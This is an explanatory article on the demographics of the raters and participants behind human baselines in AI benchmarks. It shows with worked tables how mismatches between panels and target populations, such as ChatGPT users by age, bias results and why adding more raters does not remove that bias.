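# Who stands for "human" in AI benchmarks: rater and participant demographics in human baselines, and how to correct a mismatch with the intended users

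## What a human baseline measures and where its people come from

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers run a model on the tasks and report a score, often the share of tasks it got right, so that readers can compare models. The score means little unless readers know how hard the tasks are. A score of 80% would be poor on a primary-school spelling test and very good on an examination for specialist surgeons. Benchmark builders therefore often add a human baseline, a measurement of people that readers can compare with the model's result.

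There are two kinds of human baseline. In a performance baseline, people do the benchmark's tasks and researchers score them as they score the model. In a judgment baseline, people rate or compare answers, and their verdicts serve as the standard. People who do the tasks are participants, and those who judge answers or label texts are raters. Many papers call both groups annotators, which makes it easy to confuse the two kinds of baseline.

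Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, built a performance baseline for reading comprehension in 12 languages. They recruited 480 native speakers, 40 per language, through Prolific, an online marketplace for paid studies. They replaced 39 people who left answers incomplete, failed attention checks or responded implausibly fast or slowly, so "human" in this baseline means an attentive native speaker with a Prolific account. Each participant read very short scenarios and answered a yes-or-no question about each. One scenario was "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question was whether Mary deceived Lucy. People answered 94% to 98% of the questions correctly, depending on the language. The three models tested (GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3, all old by now) ranged from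 51% in Japanese to 94% in Spanish. The human panels for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, are also performance baselines.

Some tasks have no answer key, such as the 1,200 workplace scenarios in *GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026), where a company rule gets in the way of a business goal. In one, a customer has accidentally broken a new product, the warranty excludes damage by customers, and the company wants to keep its customers loyal. The model has to follow the rule, break it, or pass the decision to a superior. Seven crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) responded to each scenario with the same options, which gave 8,400 decisions. All of them were at least 23 and had work experience, and the researchers excluded students and full-time homemakers. A model scores well when its mix of choices resembles the crowdworkers' mix. In scenarios with no extra pressure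 to bend the rule, the crowdworkers followed it 71.8% of the time, so a model that followed it far more or far less often would lose points. GAIN's human baseline is a judgment baseline rather than a performance baseline because the crowdworkers, who did the same task as the model, were not marked, and their choices are the standard.

### From a claim back to a set of people

A press release usually gives only the conclusion, that the model is better than humans or that people prefer it. Finding out who those people were takes a few steps. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4*, which announced a model that newer ones have since replaced, is a good example to practise on.

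On OSWorld-Verified, where an AI agent operates a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, GPT-5.4 completed 75.0% of the tasks, "surpassing human performance at 72.4%". A footnote cites *OSWorld* (2024), the paper that introduced the original benchmark of 369 computer tasks, for the human figure. The 72.4% is therefore the score of the people who did the tasks for a paper two years older than the model. The model's lead is 2.6 percentage points, or about ten tasks in a set of 369. Participants with a little more practice in the office software might well have closed that gap, and participants with less would have widened it.

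In the same announcement, OpenAI reports that human raters preferred GPT-5.4's presentations to those of its predecessor, GPT-5.2, in 68.0% of cases, and attributes this to better looks, more visual variety and better use of generated images. It does not describe the raters, who could be designers, contractors or office workers. A reader who takes "raters preferred" to mean "users prefer" is assuming that OpenAI's customers share the raters' taste in slides.

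A third figure comes from GDPval, a collection of work assignments from 44 occupations, on which GPT-5.4 matched or beat industry professionals in 83.0% of comparisons. Professionals produced the human work, and judges decided which piece in each comparison was better. Weaker professionals would raise the percentage, and judges with different priorities could raise or lower it.

### Pools and target populations

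Every baseline has a target population, the people it is meant to represent, even if its builders don't name one. For a product this is usually its users, while a claim about "human-level" ability needs a much wider group. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) proposed adults with at least an upper secondary education as the target population for such claims in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. The pool is the people researchers can recruit through a given platform, contractor or site, and the sample is those in the pool who took part.

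Anonymous online crowdworkers are no longer the typical source of human annotators in language technology research. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers published in the field's main conferences and journals between 2018 and 2025. Crowdworkers did 46.7% of the tasks in 2018–2021 but only 25.0% in 2022–2025. The share done by other specified groups, such as students, experts, hired assistants and colleagues, rose from 32.2% to 53.1%. The papers' own authors did 10.5% of the tasks in the later period.

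The audit has less information about who these people were because the papers gave less. Authors reported their annotators' ages in 7.3% of the later tasks, their gender in 8.3% and their political orientation in 0.7%. The rate for education was 47.0%, but this counts education as reported whenever a paper described its annotators as highly expert. A language model extracted the data and agreed with a human-checked standard on about 80% of entries. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also warn that their rates may be higher than those in the field as a whole, because they found papers by searching for annotation-related words.

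An attribute is a recorded characteristic of a person, such as age, gender, politics, education, first language or expertise. Studies differ enormously in which attributes they select for. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) selected for expertise. It has 405 questions about the outcomes of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, and 74.4% of the people in its human baseline held doctorates. The researchers matched people to questions by subfield, but the matching was looser than that suggests, since the published table of specialisms lists zoology among the backgrounds for questions on laser optics and on quantum physics. The panel answered about 20% of the questions correctly, while the models ranged from 14% to 26%.

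Other panels seem to be made up of whoever was easy to recruit. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a study of how people differ in judging whether one statement follows from another, used 22 annotators: 14 first-year master's students in computer science who took part through a university course, three of the paper's authors, and five hired doctoral students and postdocs. Most were not native speakers of English, though most had learned it early. Such a group may be adequate for showing that people disagree, but it would be poorly suited to estimating how the English-speaking public reads a sentence.

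Two papers that both report "participants from Prolific" may have drawn on quite different pools. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) recruited through Prolific, as Moskvina and colleagues did, but its 424 participants were "Fact Checkers" from a pre-qualified group with experience of testing AI models. They could look things up online and consult other AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI alone.

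Group labels need the same care. A contractor supplied the annotators for *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), an evaluation of agents that use computers. Of these annotators, 56% were in India and 24% in Nigeria. The contractor divided them into a technical and a non-technical pool, but 40% of the non-technical pool had a bachelor's degree in engineering.

A stratum is a group that researchers recruit or analyse separately. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of cognitive abilities in language models, has three strata of 12 people each: high-school students, doctoral students, and IT engineers with at least a bachelor's degree. Each stratum can have its own score, so readers can compare a model with the most relevant group. Twelve people is very few for each score, but a single average over all 36 would not describe any population of interest. HUMAINE, a study of people's preferences between chatbots, recruited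 its raters by demographic group for a similar reason.

A mismatch is a difference in make-up between the pool or sample and the target population. For example, Kawarada and colleagues acknowledge in GAIN that their crowdworkers had general work experience, and that finance experts or senior managers who face real consequences might choose differently. Whether a mismatch does harm depends on the attribute and the task. A rater's home country should have very little effect on their judgment of whether a file ended up in the right folder, but it may have a considerable effect on whether they find a joke offensive.

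### Reliability within a panel and across panels

Reliability is how consistent a measurement's results are when someone repeats it. Researchers use the word for two things that are easy to confuse.

A human baseline can measure agreement within a single panel, where several people judge the same items. A common statistic for this is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance. In GAIN, three crowdworkers who rated how realistic the scenarios were reached an alpha of 0.78, while a separate group who chose what to do in them reached 0.11. Kawarada and colleagues take the low value as a sign that the scenarios are real dilemmas, so they decline to turn the seven choices into a single correct answer by majority vote. Their reading is reasonable, although alpha alone cannot distinguish thoughtful disagreement from random clicking.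 The attention checks they used make carelessness less likely.

The other is agreement across panels, which is whether a different panel drawn for the same purpose would reach the same result. It can be high even when alpha is low, just as the share of heads over many coin tosses stays near half although individual tosses differ. The 71.8% for rule-following in GAIN averages over more than a thousand decisions, so a second batch of similar crowdworkers could get a similar figure even though the people in each batch disagree among themselves.

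High agreement within a panel does not guarantee agreement across panels. Suppose a company is building a tax assistant for the public and asks ten accountants which of two explanations of a rule is clearer. All ten may choose the one with the exact legal terms, while ten ordinary taxpayers may all choose the other. Adding forty more accountants would only make the company more confident in the wrong explanation for its users.

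A baseline can draw on a narrow group even when no one chooses a specialist panel. *PICon* (2026), which tests whether AI agents that play a persona stay consistent under questioning, recruited 63 people by snowball sampling, in which participants bring in people they know. It recruited in five waves, with running totals of 20, 30, 41, 53 and 63, and stopped once the human scores had settled. This sensible check shows that a few more people from the same chain of acquaintances would probably not have changed the result, but a chain that began elsewhere might have settled on different scores. The sample leaned towards Korean nationals, and the paper acknowledges that its recruitment method limits how representative the baseline is.

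Performance baselines have the same weakness. In SciPredict, the human experts got 26.00% of the questions right in physics, 23.15% in biology and only 8.82% in chemistry. The percentages that Sehwag and colleagues publish for degrees, fields and countries are all consistent with a panel of 39 people, 13 of them chemists. Perhaps outcomes in chemistry are that hard to predict (most of the models did worse there too). But 13 other equally qualified chemists could plausibly have scored some points higher or lower, and many of the models scored within a few points of the human average. Whether a model "exceeds experts" on this benchmark can therefore depend on which experts took part.

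Anyone who acts on a score needs different panels to agree, because the people affected by the decision are almost never the people on the panel. A company that ships whichever version its raters liked best assumes that customers would choose the same way. A safety team has a similar problem when it compares a model's knowledge of dangerous biology or chemistry with people's. If the participants did worse than people with their training normally would, the model looks more dangerous than it is. If they were much more skilled than the people likely to misuse the model, the comparison can be falsely reassuring. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, therefore requires developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited.

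The panel's influence is easiest to see when its scores serve as the scale. Burnell and colleagues propose describing a model by the percentage of people in the human sample whom it outscores. A model that scores 70 points might outscore half of a panel of graduates and four-fifths of a panel closer to the general adult population, so its reported standing would differ by 30 percentage points even though its answers were identical.

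## Naming the target population and comparing the available pools with it

The claim that a score has to support determines whether a model should be compared with graduates or with the general adult population. It helps to write the claim down before recruiting anyone, and to ask whose answers would make it true or false.

The target population depends on the claim. Suppose a company sells a tool that doctors at twenty hospitals use to draft discharge letters for patients to take home. If the company wants to claim that users prefer the new version, the target population is those doctors, the current users. If it hopes to sell the tool to hospitals abroad, the target is possible users, who may work in another language and follow other rules. Patients never open the tool, but they read the letters and act on them, so the target for a claim that the letters are easy to follow is the people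 affected by the output. Patients can't be expected to notice a wrong dose, so the target for a claim of medical accuracy is qualified professionals. All adults are the right target for broad claims, such as that the tool writes more clearly than the average person.

A launch can involve several of these claims at once, and each needs its own panel. A company can easily measure one and announce another, for example by stating in a press release that the letters are clear when it has found only that doctors approve of the drafts.

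A definition of the target should also specify a place, a period and a unit. "Users" could mean everyone with an account, everyone who opened the product last month, or all requests, in which case heavy users count many times. "US adults who used the tool at least once in October 2026, each counted once" is much less ambiguous.

### The case for asking end users

Some tasks need little of this care. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) sort labelling tasks by how much raters have to draw on their own background. Careful raters will all count the same number of Susans in a document. They may sometimes disagree about what a photograph shows, but good guidelines settle most cases. Whether they judge a remark to be sexist depends on their beliefs and experience, and no guideline can remove that influence. Kraus and Kroll argue that when end users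 need to agree with a model's decisions, developers should train and evaluate the model on judgments that represent those users.

In one cautionary story, researchers classified television programmes by violence and worked hard to make their coders agree. The coders did agree, but their coding put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

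Kraus and Kroll's own evidence is a case study of a large American technology company that had to choose between two classifiers for a guardrail, a filter that stops unsuitable questions before they reach a workplace chatbot. Of 7,795 questions from a collection with many on controversial subjects, the stricter classifier flagged 1,052 and the lenient one flagged 87. Kraus and Kroll took 50 questions that only the stricter one had flagged and showed them to 80 people on Prolific, ten questions each. To make the panel resemble the chatbot's users, they used Prolific's filters to select fluent English speakers aged 21 to 80 who had an undergraduate degree and were in one of six English-speaking countries, with an even gender split. The panel mostly thought that the questions called for a personal opinion or a value judgment, so Kraus and Kroll chose the stricter classifier.

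The argument is more convincing than the case study. Kraus and Kroll had no second panel with a different make-up, so we can't tell whether an unfiltered Prolific sample would have led them to the lenient classifier. Their filters were loose enough that a retired teacher in New Zealand could have passed them. The panel also judged whether a question calls for an opinion, and a user might well say yes and still want the chatbot to answer. Kraus and Kroll show that results from 100, 300 and 600 responses get steadily closer to the result from all 800, and conclude that the full sample matches what the whole user population would say. As with PICon's snowball sample, this shows only that the sample was big enough to represent the pool it was drawn from.

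They acknowledge that the method works best when researchers already know who their users are, and that crowdsourcing platforms do not yet represent whole countries.

### The age mix of ChatGPT's users in the United States

A company can look up its own users, but outsiders usually can't. For ChatGPT, public figures are good enough to estimate one attribute, age. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) gives the percentage of US adults in each age group who said in February 2026 that they ever use ChatGPT. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Annual Estimates of the Resident Population by Single Year of Age* (2025) gives the number of people at each age in July 2024. Multiplying each group's share of the adult population by its rate of use gives that group's users as a percentage of all adults. Dividing each of these percentages by their sum gives the age mix of users.

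| Age | Share of adults | Use ChatGPT | Users, as % of all adults | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 20.2% | 61% | 12.3% | 28.1% |
| 30–49 | 33.6% | 55% | 18.5% | 42.3% |
| 50–64 | 23.3% | 37% | 8.6% | 19.7% |
| 65 and over | 22.9% | 19% | 4.4% | 9.9% |
| Total | 100% | | 43.8% | 100% |

The total of 43.8% agrees with Pew's figure of 44% for all adults, which helps check the arithmetic and the age groups.

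People aged 65 and over make up about a tenth of ChatGPT's users but more than a fifth of adults. A panel that mirrors the public would therefore have more than twice as many older people as one that mirrors those users. Each panel is representative of a different population, so a report that calls its panel representative has to say which population it means.

The estimate is a little rough. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Populations in All Age Groups Growing in the South* (2026) gives newer counts, in which people aged 65 and over made up 24% of adults in July 2025. That would raise their share of users to about 10.5%. A bigger weakness is that the estimate includes anyone who has "ever" used ChatGPT, so someone who opens it twice a year counts as much as someone who has it open all day.

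The user population also changes quickly. In 2023 Pew Research Center found that 33% of the youngest group and 4% of the oldest had used ChatGPT. With those rates and the same census shares, older people come out at only about 5% of users. A developer who built a panel to match the users of 2023 and kept it would now have half as many older people as it needs. (Pew changed the wording of its question in 2026, so some of the latest rise may come from that.)

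### Counting people or counting messages

OpenAI also publishes usage figures, but its *Signals individual data* (2026) uses a different unit, the share of messages from each age group. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in September 2026, people aged 18 to 24 sent 30.6% of messages and people aged 65 and over sent 2.7%.

OpenAI's 2.7% covers the world and Pew's 9.9% covers the United States, so the two figures don't show that older Americans write a quarter as many messages as their numbers suggest. OpenAI also leaves out business accounts, its coding agent Codex, deleted accounts and users who opted out of training on their data. Its ages are self-reported, so a 16-year-old who gave a false birth year may well be counted among the 18-to-24-year-olds.

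Even without those differences, counting messages and counting people can give very different results. If nine people each send one message a day and another person sends eleven, that person is 10% of the users but sends 55% of the messages. The better count again depends on the claim. A developer should weight people by how many messages they send when measuring the quality of a typical reply, but count each customer once when measuring how many are satisfied.

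OpenAI sometimes counts people as well. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports language shares as percentages of adults who were active in the previous seven days, so readers have to check the unit each time.

A group's share of messages can also fall while its use grows. The 18-to-24 group sent 39.3% of messages in July 2024, so its share has dropped by almost nine points in just over two years. Yet OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that every age group sent more messages in the first quarter of 2026. Older people's messages grew faster. Rijo found that the share of messages from users with typically feminine first names rose from 42.2% to 51.8% over the same two years. A panel of mostly young men, already a poor match for this audience in 2024, would be a worse one now.

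### Who is in the pools

The next step after naming the target population is to find out who is in the available pools. Some people never sign up, some fail the screening and some leave, and each loss can change the make-up of the group that remains.

#### Mechanical Turk

For years, researchers who wanted quick, cheap answers used Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Amazon announced on the site's home page that it would close permanently on 30 September 2026. Amazon's documentation listed a workforce of more than 500,000 people in 190 countries, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026), but Amazon has not said how many were still active. The site had been in decline for years, and many workers had already moved to its competitors.

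In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) explains that the people who relied on Mechanical Turk included single parents, carers and disabled people who needed to work from home. Kauffman worked there full time after a serious illness. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a work on misinformation, reports an experiment with 200 US workers, 95 of whom were aged 26 to 35. Just over half held a degree, 46% were Democrats and 28% were Republicans.

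These figures help a reader interpret an old human baseline, but they describe a pool that researchers can no longer use. If a new panel from another platform scores differently from an old Mechanical Turk panel, it will be hard to tell whether the difference comes from a change in people over time or from the change of pool.

#### Prolific and other online samples

Prolific has more than 200,000 verified users, and researchers can filter them by characteristics such as education, as Kraus and Kroll did. Researchers can export fewer characteristics afterwards than they can filter by. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing whether people notice manipulated images, lists the exportable fields as of June 2025: sex, age, ethnicity, country of birth, country of residence, nationality, languages, student status and employment status. The list does not include education, politics or experience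 of AI, so researchers who want to compare a panel with its target population on those have to ask participants about them.

The participants in *SCOOTER* were mostly young and employed full-time, and South Africans made up a noticeably larger share than in an earlier Prolific study. That would be a problem for a baseline of American consumers, for example, if the researchers had not filtered by country.

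*It Matters How You Say It* (2026) studied how people weigh advice from AI about whether a claim is true. It used participants from Prolific, and 98 of 100 finished. Of those who finished, 58 were aged 25 to 44, only ten were 55 or over, and at least 63 had a bachelor's degree or higher. Although they worked in 88 different occupations, the panel was narrow in age and education.

Some research samples include few young adults. In *Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with human reasoning, only 10% of participants were between 18 and 30, and 35% were over 50. The share with at least a bachelor's degree was 60%, close to that in *It Matters How You Say It*, so these two samples differ more in age than in education.

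Samples also differ in their politics. The US participants in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) leaned Democratic by 43% to 26%, much like the Mechanical Turk workers. The average participant in *Position* put themselves at 3.8 on a seven-point scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative, almost in the middle. Even though samples usually lean left, a researcher can't assume that a given one does.

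Experience of AI is harder to compare because studies measure it in different ways. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 74% of participants said they interacted with AI-based systems at least occasionally. This figure isn't directly comparable with Pew's 44% for ChatGPT, because "AI-based systems" covers much more than one chatbot. Experience also doesn't imply enthusiasm. Young adults are the most likely to use ChatGPT, but McClain (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, found that they are also the most likely to think AI will be negative for society and for them personally.

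#### Contracted data workers

Large developers often get their raters from contractors, who decide whom to hire and which tasks each person sees. The developer may know little about the raters beyond their team's label. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, and a quarter relied on public assistance. Workers with complaints may have been more likely to respond, so the exact percentages may not be representative.

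Two-thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks to appear, and only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. This suggests that people with better offers tend to leave, while those who need flexible work from home have more reason to stay. Many contracted raters work outside the United States, like the Indian and Nigerian annotators in *OSWorld-Pro*.

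In the survey, 87% of respondents also said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training, so workers may lack the skills that a contractor's label implies. But people who assess model answers for a living have seen far more of them than most customers have. They may spot an invented reference that a customer would miss, or tire of a phrase that a customer would find charming.

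#### Voters on public leaderboards

On some public leaderboards, visitors type in a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The voters are self-selected. They know about the site and enjoy comparing chatbots enough to do it unpaid, so they are likely to be more interested in AI than the average user. Operators usually screen for bots and cheating rather than to control the mix of voters.

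The number of votes is also closer to the number of messages than to the number of people, because someone who returns every day can vote hundreds of times. If the site does not ask voters for their age, education or country, no one can work out how far they differ from a target population.

#### In-person panels and experts

Researchers who work with participants in person can see who they are and what they have on their screens. But this limits the pool to people who live nearby and are free at the right time, and a university panel tends to fill up with students, such as the computer science students in *In the Eye of the Beholder*.

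Researchers select experts mostly by qualification. They may rely on it too much, since two people with the same doctorate can have quite different specialisms, as SciPredict's loose matching of scientists to questions showed. Pay and available time also affect who takes part. A busy senior surgeon is less likely to accept a few hours of rating work than a junior one between posts, so a panel of "surgeons" may be younger and less experienced than the profession as a whole.

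#### What a random sample adds

Survey organisations that choose people at random have a better starting point, though they lose people too. In April 2026, 95% of the members of Pew's standing panel of US adults who were asked to take a survey did so. But the response rate was 3% after counting everyone who had declined to join the panel or had since dropped out, according to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026). People who stay on such a panel are unusually willing to answer questions. Pew can at least compare them with a known starting sample, which nobody can do for volunteers.

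Random samples can also include people who avoid online surveys. Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey Methodology* (2026) describes how the centre's contractor first sent invitations to an online survey by post and later sent a paper version to those who had not responded. Of the 5,511 people who took part, 2,694 answered on paper and 2,473 online. An online marketplace would probably have missed many of the paper respondents, although some of them could no doubt have answered online.

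### False profiles and borrowed answers

The figures for most pools are self-reported. A few false answers do little harm when the attribute is common, but they can ruin a panel when it is rare. Suppose a platform has 10,000 members, of whom 200 are nurses, and a study offers good pay to nurses. If 1% of the other 9,800 claim to be nurses, then 98 of the 298 people who qualify, about a third, are not nurses. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking about occupation before they reveal whom they need, and by adding a question that only a nurse would find easy.

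Another risk is that real participants submit AI-generated answers. The Next Web cites a 2023 study by researchers in Switzerland that found up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI models to complete their tasks. The figure is three years old and comes from one platform that has since closed, so it should not be applied to Prolific today. But the temptation to use AI has hardly shrunk, since models are much better than they were in 2023 and agents can now operate a web browser on their own.

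The usual data-quality checks were designed to catch people who click without reading. In Kraus and Kroll's study, six of 86 recruits (7%) failed an attention check, and Moskvina and colleagues replaced participants at a similar rate. Such checks are much less likely to catch someone who pastes each question into a chatbot, since the chatbot will read and follow the instructions.

Time limits can also mislead. *Position* excluded eight participants whose time on the task was in the fastest or slowest 2.5%. A rule like that removes about 5% of participants no matter how many cheat, so the number of exclusions doesn't measure the quality of the data.

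Participants who use chatbots distort performance and judgment baselines in different ways. In a performance baseline, if unaided people would get 60% of the questions right, a chatbot gets 90%, and a quarter of the participants copy its answers, the "human" score rises to 67.5%. In a judgment baseline, the raters' verdicts shift towards the chatbot's, and agreement between raters may rise because several of them are consulting the same model. A researcher who treats high agreement as a sign of quality would then mistake the contaminated data for good data.

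Supervised sessions address both problems most reliably, but they again limit recruitment to the small area that an in-person panel can draw from. Researchers can also let participants use AI openly, as *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* did within limits. The result is a baseline for people with AI tools, and the report should call it that.

### A simple measure of mismatch

Once the make-up of the sample and the target are known, one number can summarise how far apart they are. For each group, take the difference between its share of the sample and its share of the target, and ignore the sign. Add up the differences and halve the total:

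mismatch = ½ × Σ |share of sample − share of target|

The result is the percentage of the panel that would have to be replaced with people from other groups to match the target. It is 0 when the panel and the target have identical group shares and 100 percentage points when they have no group in common. Halving avoids counting each mismatch twice, since an extra person in one group means one too few in another.

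The Prolific sample in *It Matters How You Say It* is a convenient example because its ages are available in five bands. Someone using it to represent ChatGPT's users in the United States would need to divide those users into the same bands. This can be done with census figures for single years of age, assuming that everyone within each of Pew's age groups is equally likely to use ChatGPT. The table also gives OpenAI's worldwide message shares for March 2026, as reproduced by the marketing agency Thrive Agency (2026).

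| Age | Prolific sample | US ChatGPT users | All US adults | ChatGPT messages worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 14.3% | 16.4% | 11.7% | 30.3% |
| 25–34 | 36.7% | 23.0% | 17.4% | 35.8% |
| 35–44 | 22.4% | 21.4% | 17.1% | 18.6% |
| 45–54 | 16.3% | 16.0% | 15.3% | 9.1% |
| 55 and over | 10.2% | 23.1% | 38.5% | 6.1% |
| Mismatch with the sample | | 15 points | 28 points | 16 points |

The sample's age shares differ from those of US users by 2.1, 13.7, 1.0, 0.3 and 12.9 points. These differences add up to 30, and half of that is 15. Nearly all of the difference comes from having too many people aged 25 to 34 and too few aged 55 and over. To match US users, about 15 of the 98 participants would have to be replaced with people of other ages.

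The same sample is almost twice as far from the adult population. Its mismatch with messages is 16 points, about the same as for users, but in nearly the opposite direction, with too few people under 25 and slightly too many over 55. A researcher who says only that the sample "skews young" is assuming a target population without naming it.

A perfectly representative sample of American adults would represent ChatGPT's users no better. Across these five age bands, it would also be 15 points away from them, with too many older people instead of too few. If the claim is about users, paying for a nationally representative sample can waste money.

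Some mismatch is due to chance. Even a random sample of 98 of ChatGPT's US users would differ from the full group by about 8 points on average on this measure. The 15 points here are well above that, but a similar panel of 20 people could reach 15 by chance. Working out the chance level first helps avoid criticising a small panel for a mismatch that may be luck.

The size of the mismatch also depends on the bands used. For *Position*, with three age bands, the mismatch with the user mix is about 20 points, this time because the sample has too few people aged 30 or under. Wider bands can hide differences but never add any, so the 20 points here and the 15 above are not strictly comparable, and two samples should be compared using the same bands.

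A pool with a low mismatch on age may still differ from the target population in education, country or politics. In principle the measure also works for combined groups, such as graduates under 35, but these groups soon become too small for their shares to mean much, and public figures for the target are rarely that detailed. It makes sense to start with the attributes most likely to affect people's answers on the task.

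## Calculating the error that a mismatch causes

A panel with the wrong mix of people gives a wrong result only if the groups judge differently. Suppose a company asks raters whether they prefer model A or model B, with no ties allowed. Younger raters prefer A 60% of the time and older raters 40%. The company's panel is 70% younger and 30% older, but its users are 40% younger and 60% older.

The panel's result is the average of the two groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the panel, which is 0.70 × 60% + 0.30 × 40% = 54%. Using each group's share of the users instead gives 0.40 × 60% + 0.60 × 40% = 48%. The company would announce that its users prefer A, when slightly more of them prefer B. This error can happen even if every rater answers honestly and carefully.

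These numbers are invented, but the ranking of real models can also depend on the raters' age. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), which presents the HUMAINE study, reports that one model from the French company Mistral ranked first among US raters aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over.

The gap of 6 percentage points between 54% and 48% is the bias, the part of the error that stays however many people from the same pool the company adds. For any number of groups:

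bias = Σ (share of sample − share of target) × group's mean

Younger raters contribute +0.30 × 60 = 18 points and older raters contribute −0.30 × 40 = −12 points, for a total of 6 points. Here, each group's mean is the percentage who prefer A, but it could also be an average rating or test score, so the formula also works for performance baselines.

With two groups, the formula reduces to the difference in shares times the difference in means, or 0.30 × 20 = 6 points. If either difference is zero, so is the bias. If both age groups had preferred A 55% of the time, a panel with any age mix would have preferred A 55% of the time too. It doesn't matter why groups differ. If homeowners prefer B only because they tend to be older, a panel with too few homeowners is still likely to be biased towards A.

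With three or more groups, errors can also cancel by chance. A panel might have too many people under 30 and equally too many over 65. If these two groups' answers differ from everyone else's by the same amount in opposite directions, the overall result is still correct, but the errors may not cancel on another question.

The mismatch measure from the previous section sets a ceiling on the bias, which cannot exceed the mismatch times the gap between the highest and lowest group means. The worst case is that all the surplus people belong to the group keenest on A and all the missing people to the group least keen on it. This is useful when a researcher knows the make-up of a panel but not how each group voted. For example, Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives the ages of the people who vote on the company's leaderboard: 58.2% are under 35 and only 7.4% are 55 or over. Their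 mismatch with the estimated age mix of ChatGPT's US users is 19 points. If no two age groups differed by more than 20 points in how often they preferred a model, the age mix could shift its win rate by at most about 4 points. That would have been enough to reverse the top two places in September 2025, when the leader's rating implied that it would win about 53% of comparisons with the runner-up. (Scale AI's voters live all over the world, so American users are only a convenient target here.)

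The formula assumes that each group in the pool judges like the same group in the target population, which may not be true. Older people who sign up to a rating platform are probably more at ease with computers than most people their age, and might prefer A 46% of the time instead of 40%. Then even a panel with exactly the users' age mix would give 0.40 × 60% + 0.60 × 46% = 51.6%, and A would still win. Correcting the age shares, by recruitment or by weights, would not remove this part of the error.

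### Why more raters do not help

A panel's result can also miss because of chance, since another set of raters from the same pool would have voted a little differently. Statisticians combine the two sources of error in the mean squared error, the average of the squared distance between the result and the truth:

mean squared error = bias² + variance ÷ n

Here n is the number of raters, and the variance measures how much individual verdicts differ. For a choice between two options, the variance is p × (1 − p), where p is the proportion choosing A, so in the panel it is 0.54 × 0.46 = 0.2484. The square root of variance ÷ n is the standard error, the typical distance by which chance moves the result. More raters reduce the standard error but not the bias, because the bias term does not contain n.

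The standard error equals the bias of 0.06 when n = 0.2484 ÷ 0.06², which is 69 raters. The table shows the results for fewer and more raters. In it, the typical total error is the square root of the mean squared error, and the 95% interval is the range that researchers usually report around a result.

| Raters | Bias | Standard error | Typical total error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.0 points | 11.1 points | 12.7 points | 32% to 76% |
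| 69 | 6.0 points | 6.0 points | 8.5 points | 42% to 66% |
| 500 | 6.0 points | 2.2 points | 6.4 points | 50% to 58% |
| 10,000 | 6.0 points | 0.5 points | 6.0 points | 53% to 55% |

With 20 raters, the interval is too wide to base a decision on, but it contains the right answer of 48%. With 10,000 raters, it is narrow and centered on a wrong answer, twelve standard errors from the right one. A larger panel is also more likely to put A ahead wrongly, which would happen about three times in four with 69 raters and almost every time with 10,000.

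If the company instead picked 69 of its users at random and all of them answered, the typical error would be 6 points, the same as with 10,000 raters from the pool. A company that has several hundred raters should therefore spend any further money on reaching the missing older people. A company with a panel of 20 should add more raters first, because fixing the age mix would only reduce the typical error from 12.7 to 11.2 points.

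### Why agreement statistics miss the bias

Researchers often check the quality of a panel by measuring how much its raters agree. Two raters agree if both choose A or both choose B, so if a share p of raters chooses A, the chance that two random raters agree is p² + (1 − p)². This is 0.54² + 0.46² = 50.3% in the panel and 0.48² + 0.52² = 50.1% among the users. No one could tell from these figures that the panel and the users prefer different models.

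Comparing pairs of raters by age hardly helps, because it makes a moderate difference in preference look tiny. Two raters from the same age group agree 52% of the time, and two from different groups agree 48% of the time. With two groups, the gap between these rates is the square of the difference in preference, so a difference of 0.20 produces a gap of only 0.04. The bias, however, is proportional to the difference itself.

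The same thing happens with the percentage of variance that an attribute explains. Suppose the two age groups were equally large, so that half of all raters preferred A. Each group's mean would be 10 percentage points from the overall mean, so the variance between groups would be 0.10² = 0.01. The total variance of individual verdicts would be 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25, so age would explain 0.01 ÷ 0.25 = 4% of it. A researcher might well conclude from that figure that age can be ignored, although which model wins depends on the raters' age group.

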